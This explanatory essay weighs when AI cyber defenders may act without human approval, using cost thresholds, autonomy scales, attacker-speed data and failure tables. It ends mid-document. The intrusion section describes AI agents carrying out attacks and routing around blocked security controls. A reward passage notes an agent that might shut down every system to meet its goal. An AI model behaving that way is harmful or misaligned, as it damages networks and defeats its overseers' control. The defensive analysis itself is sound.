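# When AI cyber defence can be trusted to act without human approval, and what autopilots and surgical robots teach

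## What an automated defender does and what acting unsupervised means

An automated defender is any program, with or without a language model, that detects attacks on a computer network and can itself carry out response actions. A response action is a change that stops an attack or repairs its damage, such as disabling an account, blocking an address, isolating a computer or installing a patch. Larger organisations usually run such software from a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch their systems and respond to attacks.

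Software can now finish a response before anyone has read the alert, so whoever runs the network must decide which changes the software may make without a person approving or watching. A slow defence gives an intruder time to encrypt files, but a defender that mistakes the monthly payroll run for an intrusion can stop staff from being paid. Aviation and medicine are natural places to look for guidance because they have long experience of letting machines act, but an attacker can adapt to a machine's weaknesses, which weather and human tissue do not do.

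### One intrusion, from log entry to recovery

Suppose a clerk at a small manufacturer types her password into a fake login page. Three nights later, at 02:10, someone abroad uses the password to log in to her office computer. At 02:25 the intruder moves from there to a file server, and at 02:40 a program on the server starts encrypting the company's files for ransom.

The login service, the clerk's computer and the server all write log entries, which a central system collects. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an "event" as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. At 02:10 the login is only an event. The human role in this step is to choose in advance what to record. If the server keeps no log of remote connections,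 the 02:25 move will leave no trace there.

The defender then compares the login with a rule, or with the clerk's past behaviour, and raises an alert because she has never logged in from that country or at that hour. In many SOCs a person is supposed to take over at this point, but often does not get to it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Many alerts are false positives, harmless events that the defender treats as attacks. The paper's upper estimates range from 80% to 99% of all alerts, so the share either varies a great deal between SOCs or depends on who counts them.

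Investigation means gathering context, such as whether the clerk is travelling and whether her computer normally connects to that server. An analyst can look these things up, or the defender can assemble the answers for the analyst to read. The next step is to decide whether the events are an incident. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in US law, which says an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. A person can make this decision, check the software's decision, or take no part in it.

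Only the response action changes anything on the network. The defender might disable the clerk's account, or disconnect her computer or the server from everything else. These actions are all forms of containment, which limits an attack's spread without removing its cause, so the intruder's program remains on the server's disk. A person can approve the action beforehand, monitor it and stop it if necessary, or read about it afterwards.

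In recovery, staff remove the program, restore files from backup, issue a new password and lift the containment. In Microsoft's own product, people lift it by releasing the device or re-enabling the account once the investigation is complete, according to *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery often takes weeks or months, so a few minutes' wait for approval matters far less than it did at 02:40.

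Speed is the main reason for leaving people out of the earlier steps. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition of a 2023 study by two research centres, CSET at Georgetown University and CETaS at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, opens with HermeticWiper, a program that Russia launched against Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published a way to identify it, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. The study argues that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. It adds that people can keep some of the work, because large file transfers take time and even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection.

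Evidence also takes time to build up, so a defender that acts early prevents more damage but is wrong more often. At 02:10 the defender has one odd login, which supports only a weak verdict, though acting on it would at worst lock a clerk out for a night. By 02:41 the verdict is nearly certain, but the files are already disappearing.

### How the software selects an action

The oldest method is the fixed rule. Engineers specify a condition and a response, and the software carries out the response whenever the condition holds. Several such rules make a playbook, which *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020) describes as hardcoded scripts that tie responses to triggers. The manufacturer's playbook might disable any account that logs in from a new country and connects to a server within thirty minutes. Somebody chose that action months earlier, and anyone with access can read the rule. Its weakness is that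 an intruder who waits forty minutes before connecting doesn't trigger it.

A statistical detector replaces the written condition with a learned one. Its designers train a model on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary activity, or mainly on ordinary activity, and the model then scores how suspicious new activity looks. When the score exceeds a threshold that a person has set, the system follows a fixed, human-written rule for what to do. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which such models classified known threats accurately but did worse on novel attack patterns.

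In reinforcement learning, the software also learns which action to take. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023, the British edition of the CSET and CETaS study) traces the idea to experiments that trained animals with rewards. The agent acts in a simulated network, one program scores how well it did, and another uses the score to adjust the agent's behaviour. After many trials, the agent has a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. If it disables an account after a strange login followed by a server connection, it does so because similar actions scored well in training, not because someone wrote a rule for that case.

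The simulated networks were small when Lohn and colleagues surveyed them. In the second CAGE challenge, a public competition for such agents, the network had thirteen computers, with 62 observations and 158 possible defensive actions, and the winning entry considered only 36 of those actions. A network of ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings apiece, would give a thousand possible actions. Choosing the reward is also difficult. CSET warns that an agent rewarded only for keeping malware off every system may turn every system off.

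A language-model agent receives the alert and some log excerpts as text and generates a plan. It then issues a command to a security tool, such as a request to list the computer's recent connections, and receives the output as more text. It repeats this cycle until it issues a response or passes the case to an analyst. Its actions depend on the model's general training, its instructions and the text it has received so far. It can therefore deal with an intrusion that no playbook covers, but its operators cannot tell in advance what it will do, whereas with a playbook they can. Many products mix the methods. For example, a statistical score may trigger a playbook while a language model drafts the summary for the analyst.

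### Automation, autonomy and the 2023 study

Vendors use the word "autonomous" freely, and Mayoral-Vilches (2025), a roboticist, objects to this in *Cybersecurity AI*. He defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as a factory robot does when it makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system must perceive its surroundings, reason about uncertainty and adapt its actions towards a goal in situations its designers never explicitly programmed. Automation can also handle complicated settings, so by this test a playbook is automation however many branches it has, while reinforcement-learning and language-model agents are arguably autonomous.

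His main example is XBOW, an attack-testing program that searches for vulnerabilities. Its maker advertised it as fully autonomous, with no need for human input, yet the company's own security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for such reports. Mayoral-Vilches fears that buyers who believe the label will reduce human oversight at the limits of what the software can handle, where they need it and where attackers probe. He offers this as a warning and does not count the organisations that have made the mistake.

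Other writers define autonomy differently. Ko describes it as a partnership that joins human strategy to the speed and scale of software, and says it is "not full automation". The CSET and CETaS researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 23 experts over three months, and found that people meant markedly different things by "autonomous cyber defence". Their own definition is demanding. It covers systems that can harden a network, manage its devices, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them, all without direct human tasking. Such systems "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". People would still design, test, operate and audit them.

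The researchers found no system in operational use in 2023 that met that standard. The finding depends heavily on the definition, which excludes a program that isolates a laptop when one narrow condition holds, because that program does not compose a course of action. Commercial products such as Microsoft's Defender XDR now contain some attacks without waiting for approval.

The interviews also produced six requirements for a trustworthy system. Adaptability means that the system keeps working as attackers change their methods, and transferability means that it works on real networks that differ somewhat from the one it trained on. Auditability requires an archive of the system's decisions and its reasons for them, kept even when events move too fast for people to follow. Observability means that operators have enough data for an accurate, current picture of the network and the system's performance.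 Directability means that they can redirect the system or shut it down. Security means that the defender itself is protected against leaks, theft and compromise. The list does not specify how much of each property is enough, and the study calls on policymakers to set acceptance criteria and thresholds.

Frazer-Nash (2025), a consultancy that leads part of a British military research programme on self-defending systems, has since reported that several of the programme's concepts were ready to support human defenders, a more modest role than replacing them. The US government went further in its March 2026 national cyber strategy, where it promised rapid adoption of AI agents to scale up network defence, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

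### Where the person stands

In deciding how much authority to give an automated defender, the person's role matters more than what the software is called. An action is approved if a person agrees to it before it happens. It is supervised if the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. It is unsupervised if nobody watches at the time, even if people review it later. These categories don't depend on how the software selects its actions, so a ten-line script that disables accounts overnight with nobody watching is unsupervised, while even a highly adaptive language-model agent acts with approval if an analyst must agree first.

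An action that a person reviews only afterwards is still unsupervised. Mayoral-Vilches counts even asynchronous review as keeping a human in the loop, which is reasonable for a vulnerability report because the report does nothing until somebody sends it. But containment takes effect at once, so the file server may have been offline for six hours by the time the manufacturer's analyst reads the morning log.

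Mohsin and colleagues set out a finer, five-level scale for SOCs, modelled on the SAE standard for self-driving cars. The actions below follow their examples.

| Level | An action at this level | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand | Everything |
| 1, assisted | Software ranks the alerts and recommends a password reset | Decides, and resets the password |
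| 2, semi-autonomous | Software prepares to isolate a critical server and waits | Approves or refuses |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | Software removes phishing emails from mailboxes | Watches, reviews periodically, or steps in when the software flags a doubtful case |
| 4, fully autonomous | Software isolates machines during a ransomware attack and starts recovery | Audits the decisions from time to time |

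Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "human-in-the-loop", which usually implies human approval, but they describe a person "on the loop", who oversees the software and intervenes only in exceptional cases. If that oversight is only a periodic review, the software removes each email unsupervised. A SOC could therefore report Level 3 whether an analyst is watching the software or it runs unattended all weekend.

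They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted sum of how explainable the system is, how well it has performed and how certain its outputs are. As an example with invented values, isolating the file server might have a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9, with each weight set at 0.5. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is about 0.63, close to Level 2. If trust is 0.8, autonomy is 0.85, between Levels 3 and 4. A system can therefore gain autonomy by performing well, but with complete trust its autonomy is 1, however risky the task. CSET leaves room for a stricter rule, under which some actions would always need human authorisation.

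### Authority over an action in a setting

The manufacturer's defender can isolate the clerk's computer or the file server with the same command and, perhaps, the same confidence in its diagnosis. Isolating the computer by mistake stops one person from working until somebody lifts the isolation, while isolating the server by mistake may stop the whole company. The two actions differ in reach, the number of systems, users or services that one action, or one error repeated, can affect. In some settings, the standard remedy is unacceptable even when the diagnosis is correct. Ko points out that nobody should abruptly shut down the software that runs a nuclear power plant.

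It therefore makes little sense to call a whole product safe or unsafe to leave unsupervised. CSET suggests that the level of autonomy should vary with the complexity of the action, the impact of an error, the details of the deployment and the organisation's tolerance for risk. It might also change with the threat, as military alert levels do. The study observes that human defenders, too, rarely have full authority to act without further approval.

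Settings in commercial products already divide authority in this way. In Defender XDR, an administrator sets an automation level for each group of devices. The level called "Semi" allows automatic attack disruption without manual approval, according to Microsoft's instructions, although its name might suggest that a person approves first. To exclude a group from automated containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response". Automatic isolation works only on end-user workstations that the product manages, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*, which would leave out the manufacturer's file server.

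An organisation therefore has to authorise an automated defender for specific actions in specific settings. The manufacturer might let its defender isolate any office workstation unsupervised at any hour, disable an ordinary user's account while an analyst is on shift to watch, and isolate the file server only with approval.

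## Deciding which response actions need no approval

At 02:25 the manufacturer's defender has detected one odd login and one odd connection to the file server. It can isolate the clerk's computer now or call an analyst and wait, and either choice could be a mistake. Whoever sets the defender's authority must decide beforehand how likely an attack has to be before the defender acts alone, based on how much harm each mistake would do.

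### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. D is the extra loss that the attack causes while a person decides, and C is the cost of a wrong action until somebody reverses it. Assume for now that the person would decide correctly. A defender that acts at once loses nothing extra if the attack is real and loses C if it is not, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A defender that waits loses D if the attack is real and nothing otherwise, which makes its expected cost p × D. Acting at once is cheaper when

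p × D > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + D) > C, so the defender should act alone whenever p is above

p* = C / (C + D)

Only the ratio between two harms matters: the disruption from isolating a clean computer, and the damage an intruder could do while the system waits for a person's approval. The disruption from isolating a computer that an intruder does control can be left out, because the person would order the same isolation a few minutes later.

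The figures in these three cases are invented, in dollars.

| Action | C | D | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | 200 | 20,000 | about 1% |
| Isolate a payment server | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Shut down a hospital control system | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | about 98% |

The defender should isolate the laptop even when there is probably no attack. At the threshold, 99 of every 100 isolations are mistakes that together cost $19,800, and the other one saves $20,000. It should act on the payment server if an attack is more likely than not. The hospital system might run the ventilation in the operating theatres, in which case a wrong shutdown would cancel surgery and could hurt patients. The low figure for D assumes that an intruder who has just reached the controls needs time to learn what they do.

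The assumption about the reviewer is the least realistic one, since people who are tired or rushed approve wrong actions and dismiss real attacks. Suppose the reviewer approves a wrong action with probability f, and dismisses a real attack with probability m, which then costs a further L. Waiting now costs p × (D + mL) + (1 − p) × fC, and the threshold becomes

p* = (1 − f)C / ((1 − f)C + D + mL)

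If the payment server's reviewer has f = 0.2, m = 0.1 and L = $1,000,000, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. A reviewer's mistakes can only lower the threshold. This supports letting the machine act without approval, though it may be a stronger reason to improve the review.

C and D also depend on how the organisation arranges its work. Suppose the payment server's C of $500,000 represents a five-hour outage at $100,000 an hour. An on-call engineer who checks every isolation within fifteen minutes would cut C to $25,000. But the engineer could also answer approval requests just as quickly, which might cut D to $50,000. The threshold only moves to 33%, but a mistake in either direction now costs at most a tenth of what it did, so the organisation gains more from the engineer than from any adjustment of the threshold.

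The rule also treats each action's risk as independent of the others. If a faulty update makes the defender mistake the payroll program for ransomware, it may isolate all 400 of the company's laptops in the same minute. At $200 each, that would be $80,000, but the true cost is far higher because the company cannot take orders or ship goods with every office worker cut off. An organisation can reduce this risk by limiting how many laptops the defender may isolate in an hour without approval.

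Finally, the rule needs p to roughly match how often the predicted event actually happens. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the rule, but an attacker who learns the threshold may trigger the response on purpose.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Even the laptop's 1% is harder to reach than it looks. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it will flag an average of 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are real attacks, is therefore 9.9 in 1,010, or about 1%.

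If every event came from a laptop and the defender isolated the laptop at each alarm, mistaken isolations would cost about $200,000 a day and correct ones would save about $198,000. The defender would also cut off a thousand people a day, which no company would put up with for long. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 to give the 50% precision that the payment server needs. For 99% precision, the detector could raise only one false alarm every ten days, a rate of about 1 in 10 million. Catching all ten malicious events at the current false-positive rate would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%.

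*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the base-rate argument to the field. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson did not expect the problem to fade, because faster computers produce more harmless records while intrusions are unlikely to increase at the same rate.

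His answer depends on what one counts. A detector that judges whole login sessions instead of single records examines far fewer items, and a larger share of them is malicious. People can also find the causes of false alarms. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. If the monthly payroll run causes a third of the false alarms, one exception for it removes that third, but an intruder could use the same exception to avoid detection.

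### Combining evidence

The defender can look for more evidence before it acts, so it need not rely on the precision of a single alarm. With 10 malicious events in a million, the odds that any one event is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. The alarm above is 990 times as likely for a malicious event as for a harmless one (99% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 990, to about 1 to 101. If a second, independent signal of the same strength also indicates an attack, the odds rise to almost 10 to 1, and p is about 91%. A third independent signal that is only ten times as likely for a malicious event raises p to 99%.

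For the manufacturer, the signals might be the login from a new country, the connection to a server that the clerk's computer never uses, and a program that rewrites hundreds of files. Signals are independent if, once we know whether an attack is under way, seeing one does not make another more likely. The foreign login and the odd hour are not independent, because a clerk on holiday nine time zones away would produce both. Multiplying them as if they were independent would make p far too high. Two security products that read the same log are not independent either, because they share mistakes.

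CrowdStrike, which sells security software, says in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* that its threat-hunting team analyses 7 trillion events a day. Software reduces these to 14 million leads a day, and the team sends customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly a hundred a day. These figures show how much the service filters out but not how accurately, since they don't include how many notifications were wrong or how many intrusions produced no notification.

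Evidence builds up while the intruder works, so a defender must also choose when to respond. The paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between responding to every signal, which is wasteful because so many are false, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. Automated investigation shortens the wait. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads work on AI at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Software can do much of that gathering before anyone has to decide whether it may also act.

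### How fast attackers move

D depends on how much an intruder can do before a person responds. The most common measure is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. The average was 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (2026). ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four among its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

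Other companies measure how long attackers take to steal data. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and put the time from entry to theft at 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026). The 72-minute figure describes only the fastest quarter of attacks, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note. CrowdStrike also followed a criminal group that telephoned employees, took over their accounts and began stealing data in under five minutes. Breakout time would not measure this intrusion, because the group took the data straight from online services without moving to a second computer.

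The shortest figure in circulation, 22 seconds, measures how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another, not how soon the second group attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives it as the median time between entry and hand-over in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection, so the hand-over is almost immediate, but the second group may not use its access until later. In one case about 70 minutes passed before it began working by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), and only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-over.

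Many intruders move slowly. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, and for espionage the median was 122 days. All these companies sell faster response, and they count only intrusions that they or their customers found. Still, two of them, with different customers, put the average breakout time at about half an hour and found that it was getting shorter, so the trend is fairly credible.

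### From disclosure to exploitation

For patches, the interval that matters is the time from the publication of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it. Measurements of this interval differ widely. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks it, puts the mean at nearly a year in 2021 and just over a day in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a median of 80 days for 495 flaws that the company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

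Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Zero Day Clock stops counting at the earliest date in any of its exploit sources. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that one of the site's pages describes this as the date of confirmed exploitation and another as the date an exploit became available, which may be months before a criminal uses it. He adds that hardly anyone recorded exploited flaws systematically in 2018, when the series begins, and that the public catalogue of flaws doesn't give the true date of disclosure. Jericho works on a competing database, but these objections don't depend on his own figures. They make the steep curve, and the site's forecast of one minute by 2028, poor grounds for deciding what an AI may do without approval.

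Attackers exploit some flaws very quickly. Garrity found that 23.43% of the flaws in his sample showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, much as in the two previous years, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Exploitation is faster once working attack code is public. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed of flaws with public attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. Mandiant's mean time to exploit is minus seven days, which puts the average attack before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the mean below zero, so it doesn't describe a typical flaw.

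### Intrusions that AI agents carry out

AI agents may shorten these times further. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say agents did 80% to 90% of the work. They also describe attackers using Claude with OpenAI's models to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities, an intrusion that researchers discovered in February 2026. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against small, weakly defended networks.

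The most detailed timings come from an intrusion at a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which CrowdStrike reconstructed and Columbus (2026) describes in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*. One agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. When security controls blocked the first attempt, the agent took 29 seconds to switch to another route towards the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network. Seventeen minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords. The attacker compromised at least fifteen healthcare organisations in the country. CrowdStrike found this campaign and three others because the attackers had left their agents' files in open directories, so its cases come from careless attackers.

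Sources disagree about how much this has changed ordinary defence. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports Microsoft's warning that AI has given attackers the advantage. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) says that AI has not transformed practical defence, despite the hype, and Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most of the speed in the 2025 figures probably has simpler causes, such as stolen passwords and ready-made tools. The Argentine case suggests that agents mainly shorten the pauses between steps, when a human attacker would be reading an error message or thinking of another way in.

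### When the human delay decides the outcome

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues against requiring human approval for a particular class of decisions, and it separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. It argues that software can observe and analyse almost instantly, but waiting for a person to decide keeps the whole cycle at human speed, so an opponent who removes that person will be faster by orders of magnitude. It concludes that review ensures defeat in some operations, and that it adds delay without adding safety where reviewers cannot really check the machine's work. However, the article's calculations rely on the Zero Day Clock.

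The argument is sound for some actions, but the speed of an attack does not establish it by itself. Waiting for a person changes the outcome only if the damage comes after the software could have acted and before the person would have. Suppose the defender recognises an intrusion five minutes after entry and the intruder takes the average 29 minutes to spread. An analyst who responds within ten minutes contains the intruder by minute fifteen. If the intruder spreads in 27 seconds, the software is also too late, and removing the analyst would not prevent the spread. The software has to act alone if, for example, a thief with a stolen account needs ten minutes to copy the customer database and the analyst needs twenty to respond.

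ReliaQuest's figures for defenders show that containment took four minutes on average with automation and sixteen hours without. Both figures cover the entire process. The sixteen hours include every stage that people do by hand, and much of that time may be an alert waiting in a queue while somebody assembles the evidence. The figures do not show how long containment would take if software did all the investigating and an analyst on shift only had to approve the response. Slankamenac warns that this last step can still become the bottleneck, with the whole response waiting on one person. Whether it does depends on staffing, and many organisations have nobody on shift overnight.

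The speed argument is much weaker for patches. Approval makes no difference to a flaw that attackers exploited before the patch existed, and where exploitation comes months later, a day's review adds almost no risk. When attack code has just appeared, a committee that meets once a month is too slow, but an engineer who spends an hour testing the patch uses only a small part of the 48 hours. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, according to Garrity, which still leaves time for a person to review the patch. If even an hour is too long, the defender can block outside access to the vulnerable program while the engineer tests the patch.

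The same approach works for intrusions. At 02:25 the manufacturer's defender can cut off the clerk's computer, which does little harm if it is wrong, and ask an analyst whether to isolate the file server. If the intruder has no other way in, the server's D shrinks to almost nothing while the analyst decides. By 02:41 this no longer works, because the program is already running on the server and destroying more files every minute. A company that cannot reach an analyst at that hour may reasonably authorise the defender in advance to isolate that one server when several independent signals agree.

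Speed matters least in recovery, which is slow anyway, and against patient intruders. A spy who has been inside for 122 days will do little extra harm during a twenty-minute discussion. Acting too soon may even warn him before the defenders have found all his ways in.

### Sorting the common actions

Slankamenac's principle is that software should have less authority as an action becomes harder to reverse, reaches further or changes who has access to what. He suggests that leaders decide which processes can tolerate immediate action and accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of the actions will be mistakes that somebody has to reverse by hand. But one error rate for every action makes little sense. Under the threshold rule, that rate is much too strict for a laptop, where acting remains worthwhile until 99% of the actions are mistakes. It is about right for the hospital system, where he would presumably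 want a person to approve the action anyway.

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* also favours defence at machine speed, but on four conditions: the software knows what each asset does for the business, its actions are narrow, people can reverse them quickly, and they can see why it acted. The first condition directly affects C. A laptop that looks like any other may control a laboratory freezer, and a defender without an accurate inventory will estimate the cost of isolating it at $200, as it would for an ordinary laptop.

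The table sorts common actions for an ordinary organisation. The last column is a starting point that can change with the local consequences, and official rules may require approval regardless.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Reach | Time pressure | Effect on safety | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy logs and memory as evidence | Nothing to undo | One system | High, since memory contents vanish | None | Software, unsupervised |
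| Block a known malicious domain | In seconds | Everyone who uses it, usually nobody | High | Low | Software, unsupervised |
| Isolate one office laptop | In minutes, once someone checks | One user | High | Low, if the laptop controls no equipment | Software, unsupervised, with an hourly limit |
| End a user's sessions and disable the account | In minutes, though the user may miss urgent work | One user, several services | High during data theft | Low in an office, serious for a doctor on duty | Software, supervised; unsupervised at night for ordinary staff |
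| Isolate a shared server | Connection in minutes, lost transactions perhaps never | A department or the whole company | High once encryption starts | Depends on what the server runs | A person, or advance permission for a named server |
| Disable an administrator's account | Only if another administrator can still log in | Many systems | High | Indirect, since it may hinder repair | A person |
| Install a patch on working servers | Often, but a rollback can fail | One server to all of them | Hours to days | Depends on what the servers run | A person, after a test |
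| Reset every password | No, users must all log in afresh | Everyone | Hours | Serious where staff need records urgently | A person |
| Delete files or wipe a machine | Only from a good backup, and evidence is lost | One machine to many | Low after isolation | Depends on the data | A person |
| Shut down or alter industrial or medical controls | The setting perhaps, its physical effects no | A plant, a ward or the public | Varies | Direct | A person who understands the process |

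Some actions in the table are less safe than they look. An IP address may host thousands of harmless sites beside the malicious one, so blocking it can affect many more sites than blocking a domain. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its consequences. An engineer can reconnect the payment server in a minute, but that won't bring back customers who gave up and bought elsewhere.

The actions at the bottom of the table should still require human approval even when the defender reports a very high p. If a wrong shutdown at the hospital would really cost $50 million, not $5 million, the threshold rises from 98% to 99.8%. A 98% threshold allows one mistake in 50 and a 99.8% threshold allows one in 500, and a hospital may never see enough such alarms to know which rate its defender achieves. Waiting for approval usually does little harm there. It would be dangerous, though, if an intruder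 may already be changing the doses that infusion pumps deliver. For those cases, the hospital needs someone who can answer at once and a fallback that its staff have rehearsed, such as disconnecting the pumps from the network while they keep running on their local settings.

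## Finding out how an automated defender fails

The threshold rule used a cost of $200 for wrongly isolating a laptop. That figure assumes the defender isolates the intended laptop, leaves the others alone, and reconnects it when a technician says so. If one of those assumptions fails, the real cost may be thousands of times higher, and the formula won't show it. So somebody should list the ways an action can go wrong before anyone estimates its cost. Safety engineers have three established methods for doing this.

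### Three methods and what each misses

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts take each part or step of a system and write down how it can fail, what the effect would be, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The US military was using the method by the late 1940s. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can mislead, because a rare failure that stops the whole company (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same score of 100 as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5). Analysts also consider failures one at a time, so they tend to miss harm that needs two failures together or that occurs while every part is working.

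A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. At each step, analysts ask whether any one cause would be enough or whether several must occur together. Suppose the outcome is that nobody at the manufacturer can log in as an administrator. This happens only if the defender disables all the ordinary administrator accounts and the emergency account also fails. The defender might disable the ordinary accounts because of a faulty update (say a 1% chance in a year) or because an attacker tricks it (2%), so the combined chance is about 3% a year. If the emergency account fails one time in ten, the chance of a lockout is 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.3% a year.

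Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. If the defender can also disable the emergency account, one faulty update may remove both, and the chance of losing both rises towards 3%. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems, or a system and its backup, together. A fault tree can reveal it, but only for outcomes that somebody thought to put at the top of the tree. The probabilities are also of little use against an attacker, who can cause two unlikely events on the same night.

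Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, to find commands that could be unsafe even when nothing is broken. They name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of which people and programs control what, and what information comes back to them. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow in four cases: the controller doesn't issue it; the controller does issue it; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or its effect ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these things, such as out-of-date information.

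Suppose a thief has stolen a night supervisor's password, and the defender disables the account at 02:25. The verdict is right and the command works, but the supervisor needs that account to stop a machine on the factory floor. The question about timing leads to this case, which a list of broken parts would omit. However, the method gives no probabilities, and its lists can become very long. It also depends on the diagram, because nobody will ask about the link between office accounts and factory machines if the diagram omits it.

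### A worked table for disabling an account

A small team can begin with failure mode and effects analysis because it needs only a table and people who know the network. This example covers a single response action.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | How it would show | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong user | Two employees share a name, or a computer has changed hands | An innocent person cannot work, and the intruder still can | A call to the help desk, while the suspicious activity continues | Match the account's unique number, and check that the activity stops |
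| Right user, wrong time | The defender has no data on shifts or duties | A doctor loses patient records during an operation | A call from the ward, perhaps after the harm | Require approval while certain staff are on duty, and give them a second way in |
| Every administrator at once | A faulty update, or a rule that mistakes maintenance for an attack | Nobody can repair the network or the defender | Failed logins, and warnings in mailboxes that nobody can open | Cap the number of accounts, and keep an emergency account beyond the defender's control |
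| Reported but not done | The login service accepts the command and then fails, or old sessions stay open | The SOC closes the case while the intruder carries on | Nothing, unless somebody checks | Read the account's state afterwards, and end its open sessions |
| Not reversed | The reviewer clears the alert but nobody restores the account | Someone sits idle for days or borrows a colleague's password | Complaints, or a daily list of disabled accounts | Set an expiry time, and name a person responsible for each case |

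The fourth row deserves the most attention, even though the third looks worse. A company notices within minutes that all its administrators are locked out, but it may take weeks to notice that the log records "account disabled" when the defender has only sent the command.

One failure in the table can also cause another. If the defender disables every administrator account and reversing that action requires an administrator, the third failure causes the fifth. The team will only notice this if they reread the table with pairs of rows in mind.

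### The main classes of failure

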